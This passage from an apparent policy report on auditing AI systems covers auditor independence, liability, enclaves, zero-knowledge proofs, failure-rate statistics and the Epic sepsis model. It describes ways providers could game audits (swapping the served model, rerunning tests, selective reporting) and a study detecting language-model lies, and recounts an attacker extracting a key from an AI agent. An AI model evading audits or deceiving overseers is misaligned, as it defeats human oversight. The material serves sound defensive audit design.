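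Some newer schemes examine the product more directly. The American accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC have announced a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical testing of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

The table compares three present arrangements with the Gujarat trial.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Main protection | Main weakness |
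|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessments | METR and the company agree | Donors | No fee to lose | The company controls access |
| Accenture's work at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture does not depend on Anthropic's fees | Accenture also sells services built on Claude |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation seeking it | The same organisation | An accreditation body supervises the certifier | It covers processes more than models |
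| Gujarat trial | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Unannounced re-checks | It needs many similar auditors and something measurable |

### The dispute over the White House accord

Who counts as an auditor is now a pressing question because each of the White House accord's six signatories is due to hire one by the end of December. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

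Accredited firms object that the accord doesn't define an auditor's qualifications. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also omits what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent review of the auditors' work and, "where appropriate", accreditation.

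Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from a rule requiring accreditation. The complaint about the accord is still correct, and most of the proposed remedies are sensible, but the case for accreditation is weaker. Desai concedes that experience in checking controls doesn't qualify a firm to assess every part of an AI system. Technical expertise doesn't either, because evaluators may understand how a model behaves but have less practice in testing whether a company's paperwork is accurate.

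Civil-society groups worry more about what the auditors will examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most and "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring tools, whose required audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, a problem that better-qualified auditors would not have fixed.

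Researchers have tended to favour accreditation that leaves room for specialists. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of certificate, with extra qualifications in areas such as cybersecurity, and would let people without a certificate do limited technical work under an accredited lead. Evaluators have also begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND and others founded in December 2025, has a standard that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids pay that depends on the result. Unlike an accreditation body, the forum has no official power to stop anyone from working as an evaluator.

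The six companies could answer much of Desai's criticism without a new law. When announcing an auditor's appointment, each could publish the auditor's name and qualifications, the scope of the audit, and any other business the auditor does with the company.

### How long the appointment should last

An auditor who stays for years learns where the important records are and notices when something changes, but may also become reluctant to embarrass people who have become friends. The lawyer Lilian Edwards told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

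Short, renewable contracts are a poor solution because each renewal gives the company a chance to punish an unwelcome finding. A fixed term of several years that the company could not extend, or end early without cause, would put less pressure on the auditor. Financial regulators have reached different compromises. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years but lets the firm stay, while the EU generally requires a change of firm after ten.

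People also move between auditors and the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before an auditor joins a company they have audited, or before someone audits a former employer. If that left too few experts, people who had recently left the company could do narrow technical tasks as long as they did not lead the audit.

### Who is liable for a wrong opinion

If an auditor carelessly reports that a model's safeguards are sound and they later fail, the company that hired the auditor could sue for breach of contract. A customer who relied on the report and suffered a loss would often find it harder to sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on a careless audit could not sue the accountants for negligence because the lender was not their client. The judges feared that auditors would otherwise owe unlimited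 sums to people they had never heard of. The rules now vary between countries and American states, and how they would apply to an AI audit is largely untested.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors could face too much liability. An auditor with thirty staff can't pay for the damage that a frontier model might do, and a company might sue if its share price fell after a critical report. Careful auditors could therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need an audit.

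One proposal is a limited "safe harbour" that would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. An auditor who signed off without checking would lose this protection. The proposal is meant to avoid a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable, and it rejects giving developers broad immunity in return for a shallow audit. The difficulty is that the field hasn't yet agreed on what counts as accepted practice.

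### How few bodies can do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimated that, as of January 2026, specialist nonprofits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in total working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

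Cost also limits auditing, since even the shallowest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would take hundreds of thousands of dollars. Prices are hard to find because most evaluators negotiate confidential contracts with each company.

Evaluators of frontier models depend more on their clients' goodwill than financial auditors do, because there are few developers to evaluate. A financial auditor who loses one client can look for another among thousands, while an evaluator who falls out with one developer may lose access to a large part of the field. A developer can also stop cooperating without giving a reason, so outsiders may never learn whether a critical report was the cause. An evaluator might therefore write "we found limited evidence" when "the company could not support its claim" would be more accurate. Evaluators may also soften their criticism for fear that bad publicity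 will discourage other companies from taking part.

Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to fill some of the gap, since many already have the technical skills. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic could add far more people. If Anthropic spends its $1 billion evenly, it will spend about twice the British institute's budget each year. But many of the new evaluators would then have been trained inside one developer, which also paid for their training.

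### Proposed remedies and their problems

Licensing would let a public body keep unqualified people out and strike off those who do poor work. California has created a register of AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues want to go further, with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors. But a licensing body needs to know what good work looks like. If it acts too early, it may lock in weak methods and favour large firms that can afford the paperwork. A licence also doesn't remove the temptation to please the client, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed.

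Compulsory rotation of auditors limits friendships between auditors and company staff, and means that a new auditor will eventually review the old one's work. But it also loses knowledge that took the old auditor months to acquire, and there may be no qualified replacement. If the company chooses the replacement, rotation gives it regular opportunities to look for someone lenient.

Pooled fees would deal with the conflict more directly. Companies would pay a levy into a fund, and an independent body would use it to hire and assign auditors. The levy could be small, since 0.1% of a company's $10 billion annual revenue is $10 million, enough for ten audits at $1 million each. But a fund needs a law to make reluctant companies pay, and whoever runs it could become too close to the industry. Auditors who no longer compete for clients may also put in less effort, which is why the Gujarat trial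 included re-checks.

Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they only have a financial stake in the losses they cover, and some are already trying to exclude AI harms from their policies.

Auditors employed by the government would need no fees from developers and could have legal powers to demand records. Governments often struggle to match private salaries, although the British institute has recruited a sizeable technical staff. Government auditors are also exposed to political pressure, particularly if the government is a large customer of the developers or wants them to beat foreign rivals.

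The evidence from Gujarat favours pooled fees with re-checks over licensing or rotation alone. A regulator could try this first with hiring tools, by assigning the auditors itself and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. Frontier AI has too few auditors to assign them at random, but a fund could still pay for second opinions on a random sample of audits if developers agreed in advance to give the second team the same access as the first.

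## Protecting trade secrets, personal data and security during an inspection

Each new audit team increases the number of outsiders who could leak a company's secrets. Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks, and some incentive to exaggerate the risk. The right safeguard depends on the harm a leak would do, so a company that withholds a record should have to give a specific reason.

### Five reasons for withholding records

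Commercial secrets are the most common reason for restricting an auditor's access to records. A rival that learned how a frontier developer filters its training data might save months of work, so the developer can reasonably refuse to let an auditor keep a copy of a document describing the process, or reject an auditor who also advises the rival. It has a weaker case for refusing to let the auditor read the document. American and European law protect a trade secret as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and showing it to someone under a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally forfeit that protection. Commercial secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold the names of the people who approved a release, since those are rarely worth much to a competitor.

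A leak of personal data harms people who never agreed to the audit, such as the patients in the hospital's sepsis file. Even so, privacy law seldom forbids an inspection outright. EU law allows an organisation to hand over personal data when another law requires it, and American rules let hospitals disclose records to health oversight agencies without patients' consent. The hospital can replace names with codes and remove any details the auditor doesn't need. Even with codes, a 94-year-old on a small ward may be easy to recognise, so the auditor should still work on the hospital's own system.

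Some records would help an attacker, such as a list of unfixed security flaws or a plan of the servers that hold a model's weights. The objection to sharing a list of flaws is strong until they are fixed and much weaker afterwards. An auditor checking security has to see this material but can do so on site, while one checking a hiring tool for bias doesn't need it.

Hazardous information, such as a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a virus more dangerous, should be kept from the public and most of the audit team. A vetted biologist should still be able to read it and tell the other auditors how serious it is.

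Legal privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential. The company can withhold a lawyer's memo on whether a release would be legal, but it can't make an ordinary test report privileged by copying in a lawyer. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The usual check is a privilege log, which lists the date, author, recipients and general subject of each withheld document. If an entry looks doubtful, a judge or an independent lawyer can read the document and decide whether it is privileged.

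### Controls during the inspection

The first control is a confidentiality agreement, which should specify what the auditor must keep secret, for how long, and when to destroy any copies. It should not cover the auditor's conclusions or prevent the auditor from reporting a danger to a regulator. Hurel and colleagues also recommend that the company check the auditor's security before granting access and require prompt notice of any breach.

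The most sensitive documents can stay in a reading room on the company's premises, where auditors take notes but no copies. Lawyers in software disputes often inspect source code this way. Copies given to outsiders can leak. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But a company can make a reading room nearly useless by opening it for only a few hours a week. Auditors should also leave with a hash of each important document so they can later prove what they read.

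For records on a computer, the company can lend the auditor a machine that cannot export files and an account that expires automatically. Auditors should write their findings on a different machine, because the company may be able to read whatever they type on the machine it lent them.

Dividing the inspection team into need-to-know groups limits the damage any one person can do. Two specialists might read about the training methods while the rest of the team sees only the specialists' conclusions. But if the company divides the material too finely, nobody can compare the records, so at least one auditor should see both the test results and the approvals.

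Logging every search auditors run and every file they open discourages misuse and helps to trace leaks, but it also shows the company what they are looking for. Staff who see five searches for "waiver" will expect questions about waivers. The company's security team can prevent this by keeping the log from the people under audit unless it suspects a leak.

Under the most restrictive arrangement, the company runs the auditor's tests itself. This protects the model well, but the company could run a different model, or repeat a test until it gets a good score. The auditor can make both harder by requiring a hash of the model before revealing the test, watching the run and collecting the raw outputs. But the company still sees the questions and could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident.

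### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave solves this last problem by keeping the questions from the company and the model from the auditor. It is an isolated part of a computer whose chip encrypts the memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read what is inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how it works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that anyone can use to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
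2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results. This signed statement is an "attestation". The auditor and the company each compare it with the hashes of the software they agreed on. A fresh random number in the request prevents anyone from passing off an old attestation as new.
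4. If the hashes match, the company sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in encrypted questions. The software runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

These protections fail if the software itself leaks data. Both sides therefore need to inspect it, but the company's code for running the model may also be secret. Trask and colleagues' method lets each side black out parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

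Trask and colleagues tested an enclave with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using one NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, supplied questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a private benchmark that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set. The team says this was the first time an enclave had protected one organisation's proprietary model and another's closed benchmark together. A 2024 pilot had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. Citing NVIDIA, the team put the extra computing at less than 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware.

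The test still required a lot of trust in Google. Rewriting the company's code to use only public functions would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of the code would stay uninspected. Google also owned the cloud and ran the service that verified the attestation, and several Google employees co-wrote the paper. Most importantly, the paper describes no check that the weights Google loaded were the ones it uses to serve customers.

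An earlier prototype did check that customers were served the audited model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran safety tests on Llama 3.1, a public model with 8 billion parameters, and designed a public log to record the results and a hash of the model. When a customer sends a question, a second enclave loads the provider's model and runs it only if its hash matches the one in the log. The customer gets a signed receipt that links the reply to the audited model.

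The prototype was slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the gap came from running the model on general-purpose processors, as the enclave only about doubled the cost of doing so. Memory limits forced the researchers to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a standard accuracy test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version.

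Enclaves could suit smaller systems too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes them for public bodies that use AI to assess grant applications. The largest models are harder to audit this way because they run on many chips at once, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that auditors may not learn much from the output of one chip. Anyone using an enclave must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Repeating the test on another manufacturer's hardware would make the result more credible, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also creates another place where secrets could leak.

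### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It shows that somebody performed a stated computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs.

Suppose a hiring tool multiplies an applicant's years of experience by one secret weight and a test mark by another, then adds the results. The weights are 3 and 5, so an applicant with four years' experience and a mark of 2 scores 3 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 22. The company can prove the score without revealing the weights:

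1. The company picks two random numbers, here 6 and 1, to use as masks. It then publishes a "commitment" to each weight and each mask. A commitment hides a number but prevents the company from changing it later.
2. The company scores the applicant with the masks in place of the weights and announces the result, 6 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 26.
3. The auditor picks a random number, here 7.
4. The company multiplies each weight by 7, adds the matching mask and reveals the totals, 27 and 36. The mathematics of the commitments lets the auditor confirm that these totals come from the hidden numbers.
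5. The auditor scores the applicant with the totals: 27 × 4 + 36 × 2 = 180. This should equal the result from step 2 plus 7 times the claimed score, and 26 + 7 × 22 is indeed 180.

If the company had claimed a score of 25, the auditor would have expected 201. The company could get away with the lie only by guessing the 7 before step 2, and real systems choose from far too many numbers for that. The auditor can't work out the weights either, because a total of 27 could come from a weight of 3 and a mask of 6, or a weight of 2 and a mask of 13. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, which makes every possible weight equally consistent with the total.)

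A language model needs billions of such multiplications, along with other steps, and the software combines them into one proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that a reply came from it. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve can handle Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, at around 111 tokens a second on one H100. By default, each proof checks only one token of the output.

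Solberg's system, Sable, generates proofs for whole replies from a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. But it isn't zero-knowledge, meaning each proof reveals a little about the computation. About 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models that are already public.

Both systems also produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary chips round their results in ways that vary from run to run, so both systems substitute a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version chose the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such a proof doesn't cover what the provider actually served. Song's alternative checks random samples of the real computation and allows for rounding, but at its default setting a provider could skip just under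 half of the computation and still pass.

| Demonstration | Model | Cost | Left unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues, enclave | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times an ordinary graphics chip | That the full model behaves like the compressed one |
| Trask and colleagues, enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | Less than 5% extra computing | That customers get the tested model; that the uninspected code is safe |
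| Anthropic's FlashProve, zero-knowledge | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | 71–93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to read the text | By default, all but one token; that the original model would give the same reply |
| Solberg's Sable, not zero-knowledge | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 41–50 times as long as computing the reply | That the original model would give the same reply |
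| Song's FlashProve-Next, zero-knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds per proof | Up to almost half of the computation |

Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of up to 130.6 seconds to check 512 tokens on models of up to 13 billion parameters, whereas developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens.

### Checking that customers get the tested model

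A provider could show auditors a careful model and serve customers a cheaper one, which researchers call "fairwashing". Song also lists less obvious substitutions, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high or changing the hidden instructions. Enclaves and proofs can expose these substitutions, but only if the provider also uses them for the replies it sends to customers.

Proving which model produced every reply would cost too much, but an auditor may need proof for only some of them. The auditor could open ordinary customer accounts, save the replies, and later ask the company to prove that a random few came from the model it had committed to before the audit. Because the company wouldn't know which accounts belonged to the auditor, it would risk getting caught each time it substituted another model.

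None of this helps much with governance records. A proof can't show whether a committee's minutes are accurate, or whether the hospital correctly recorded which patients had sepsis, so auditors still depend on reading rooms and interviews to check these things.

### Auditors as a security risk

Auditors who work with several developers are attractive targets for hackers. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year.

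In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app switched off its login check without warning. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for the key to METR's account with an AI company. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use huge amounts of computing and because the credits were free, so no bill arrived.

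In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database should have held only results from public models, but somebody had included sensitive data from other models. An outside researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any private data.

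METR then separated its public website from its internal systems, began to review researchers' public apps before launch, and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. It also hired a head of security and paid an outside firm to attack its systems. Few auditors have published anything as frank as METR's account of the incidents, although METR and its security consultants investigated them themselves, and some of the AI companies it works with suggested minor wording changes before publication.

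Both incidents began with ordinary mistakes, and METR's strict rules for its most secret material could not prevent somebody from putting sensitive data in the wrong database. Companies can limit the damage by giving auditors keys that expire quickly and have a spending cap, which METR couldn't set on the stolen key.

### Regulators and freedom of information

Confidential information can also leak from regulators. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and traded on companies' unpublished results. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

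Companies also worry that a competitor or journalist could use freedom-of-information law to get their records from a regulator, but legal protections reduce this risk. US federal law exempts confidential commercial information, and federal agencies generally warn a company before releasing material it has marked as confidential. California exempts the incident reports and risk summaries that developers file under SB 53. EU institutions can refuse a request that would harm commercial interests or undermine an inspection, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In each case, officials or judges make the final decision, not the company.

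A regulator can largely avoid having to release a company's documents under US freedom of information law by reading them on the company's premises, since the law covers only records that an agency has obtained and controls. But then nobody can later check what the agency saw or why it failed to act. At a minimum, the agency should keep a list of the documents it read, with a hash of each.

### Candid records in court

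Companies have more reason to fear lawsuits. A surgical patient who sues the hospital could use the waiver for the sepsis model and the data scientist's vote against the release as evidence that managers knew about the fault.

Some companies try to keep investigation reports from opponents in lawsuits by having their lawyers commission the investigations, but this doesn't always work. After its 2019 data breach, the bank Capital One had a security firm report to its outside lawyers. A federal court ordered Capital One to give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway for business reasons.

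In most American federal courts, a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else, so its lawyers will usually advise against sharing one. Congress has made an exception for banks, which can share privileged documents with their supervisors and still withhold them from others.

A similar law for AI could let developers and hospitals show candid records to regulators or approved auditors without giving up any legal protection the records already have. The regulator could still order changes or impose fines.

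Such a law could shield wrongdoing. A 2005 American law, for example, protects certain reports that hospitals and other health-care providers prepare for patient-safety organisations, to encourage providers to learn from mistakes. In 2016, the US health department said that some providers appeared to be keeping legally required records only in the protected system and then refusing to disclose them.

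An AI law could reduce this danger by protecting only the auditor's copy and any analysis written for the audit. The patient's lawyers could still demand the original test results, waiver and minutes from the hospital. Protection should also lapse if the organisation lied to the auditor or hid a continuing danger. Under these limits, the committee's own words could still be used in court, so its members would still be tempted to write less down.

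## Estimating reliability from outputs and logs

Even if staff write few candid records, a regulator can count how often a system fails. With black-box access, the regulator can run cases that have known answers, repeat a question to see if the answer changes, and compare how the system treats different groups of people. Logs show what happened in real use. The regulator can use these tests and logs to estimate a failure rate with a known margin of error, as long as it controls which cases are counted, but they don't explain why the system fails.

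### What a clean run of tests can prove

If a system fails in a proportion p of all cases, it passes one randomly chosen case with probability 1 − p. It passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the regulator wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

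p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 tests, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by a statistician named Hanley. It tells surgeons not to assume that a technique is safe just because no patient in a series was harmed.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
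|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three thousand tests without a failure can't rule out many failures a day in a popular chatbot, which handles far more than a million requests daily. One failure in those tests would raise the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate from about 1,000 to about 1,600 per million requests.

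The upper limit is the highest failure rate that fits the evidence reasonably well, so it makes a poor estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such a cautious figure in a later decision can backfire. Suppose a hospital's old tool failed 30 of 3,000 tests, a rate of about 1%, and a new tool passed all 100 of its tests, which gives an upper limit of about 3%. A hospital that treated 3% as the new tool's failure rate would keep the old one, although nothing suggests that the new one is worse.

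Winkler and co-authors would combine the test results with whatever else is known, such as how often similar tools fail. An analyst who assumes no prior knowledge must still choose among several standard ways of doing so. After 3,000 tests without a failure, one gives a best estimate of one failure in 3,002 uses, and another gives one in 6,002.

Similar reasoning applies when a system fails some of its tests. The hospital in the earlier example required its sepsis model to catch 85% of cases, and the retest on surgical wards caught 45 of 50, or 90%. A model that really caught only 80% would do at least that well about one time in twenty. The hospital had therefore followed its rule without showing that the model met the standard. Catching 180 of 200 cases, also 90%, would raise the lower confidence limit on the model's true detection rate from 80% to about 86%.

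### When the limit is wrong

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the uses that matter, and a supplier that picks its own cases can easily break that assumption. For example, a hiring tool might handle every CV correctly except those with a career break, and wrongly reject 5% of those. If one CV in fifty has a career break, the tool's overall failure rate is 0.1%. A supplier that leaves those CVs out could run three million tests without a failure and report an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, which is a thousand times lower than the true rate. The supplier might do this without intending to mislead anyone, by testing the tool on the tidiest CVs it had.

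A company can also publish only its favorable results. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a batch of 3,000 tests has about a 5% chance of producing no failures. A company that ran fourteen batches would have a roughly even chance of getting at least one such batch to publish. The published figures would be accurate but would provide little evidence of reliability, and an auditor could learn this only from the records of the other thirteen batches.

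Near-copies of a question can increase the number of tests without adding evidence. Suppose a developer writes 30 versions of each of 100 questions. If the system always gets all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%.

Even a well-chosen sample only reflects conditions when it was drawn. The supplier may later update the model, or the hospital may buy new monitors. If 2% of next year's cases are of a kind that nobody tested, the tests can't rule out failure on all of them, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. The regulator should therefore draw the cases itself, from recent use, after the supplier has finalized the version to be tested. It should keep the cases secret until the test and draw new ones after any large change.

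### Sampling records

An auditor can use the same formula to work out how many records to read. If 1% of the entries in a log are faulty, the chance that 299 randomly drawn entries are all sound is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. The auditor therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty entry. The number of draws needed hardly depends on the size of the log. An auditor needs no more than 299 draws for the hospital's 17.5 million yearly scores, and about 260 for a file of 1,000 entries.

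The auditor, rather than the company, has to draw the sample from a complete list. If the company's staff choose the entries, they will probably choose good ones. If they learn which entries the auditor wants before handing over the log, they can alter those entries first. The company can avoid suspicion of tampering by giving the auditor a hash of the numbered log before it learns the random numbers that select the sample.

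An auditor can also miss a fault in an entry they read, as readers often did in the tests by Dai and colleagues. An auditor who catches half of the faults needs to read 598 entries instead of 299. Comparing each entry with a second record, such as the patient's chart, may be a better use of time than reading the extra entries.

Random sampling is good at finding recurring problems but can easily miss a single event. If a log of 100,000 entries contains one forged approval, 299 random draws have a 0.3% chance of including it. It makes sense to read every release approval and waiver, since there may be only a few dozen, and to sample the routine entries. Even if all 299 sampled entries are sound, a log of that size could still contain about 1,000 faulty ones.

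### Turning logs into failure rates

Logs have an advantage over tests because they show how the system performs in real use. But calculating a failure rate requires the total number of cases as well as the number of failures. If an incident log contains twelve missed cases of sepsis, that could be 20% of 60 cases or 1% of 1,200. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should plan for this before launch, because information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover later. For the sepsis model, the log would need to include every patient the model scored, the model version and ward, and which patients later developed sepsis.

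Some failures are missing from logs because nobody discovers them. An employer that uses an AI screening tool can see how well the people it hired perform, but not how well the rejected applicants would have done. A regulator can detect mistaken rejections only by testing the tool on people whose abilities are known from another source, or by persuading the employer to interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants.

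### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of outsiders using outputs and logs to check a developer's accuracy figures involves a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

Studies of such models usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 4, and three without it score 6, 3 and 1. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

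In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, comparing its scores with patients' records for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alarms in 6,971 stays (18%). *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, notes that only 12% of the alarms were correct.

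*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of this first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Because results varied this much, a hospital could not safely rely on another hospital's result, whether good or bad.

Epic has since replaced the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates the second version to November 2022 and says it is trained on local data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time the results broadly supported Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86,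 which its staff gave the researchers in an online meeting.

A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms, because sepsis is rare. When Wong and colleagues set the alarm to catch 60% of the cases they counted, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch that share varied from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a threshold that worked at one hospital could have been badly wrong at another.

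The result also depends on which cases researchers count. The new version can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. Counting predictions instead of patients makes an even bigger difference. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* scored one sepsis model on one set of records both ways and got an AUROC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. A regulator should therefore decide how to count before seeing any results.

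A model already in use can also influence the records researchers use to judge it. The 2026 study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. A false alarm might prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient could then be counted as a sepsis case, making the alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not study whether the model saved lives.

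As of August 2025, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of the Epic sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one. A regulator that asks whether the model is reliable needs to specify the version and the hospital.

### Trading queries for access

Outputs exposed the sepsis model's weaknesses, but they are not enough to answer every question. Goyal and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of what an auditor gains from more queries, deeper access and more computing power. They trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and varied its computing power by changing its number of parameters (adjustable values). They first gave the auditor only the audited system's output, then added the system's raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output).

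| | Fairness gap | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the real answer, or the answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries | 4 to 100 per estimate | 1 to 1,400 per classifier | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
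| Auditor's parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness audit, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditor had at least moderate computing power. More computing power reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3. The small effect of deeper access makes sense, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. Similarly, an auditor who tests a real hiring tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women may be wrong about the gap by about 4 points either way, and looking inside the tool won't reduce that error.

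Falsified answers were much harder to detect. In this task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the system's response to a similar input that had received the opposite decision. When the auditor could see only the final yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the other settings, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped only up to about 100 per classifier.

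This is a problem for a regulator who relies on a company to pass on a system's answers, because a yes or no answer contains no trace of the input that produced it. Enclaves and cryptographic proofs can address the same kind of dishonesty more directly by checking that customers get the tested model.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which language models judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model under those instructions misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the auditor's average AUROC was 0.90. With one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

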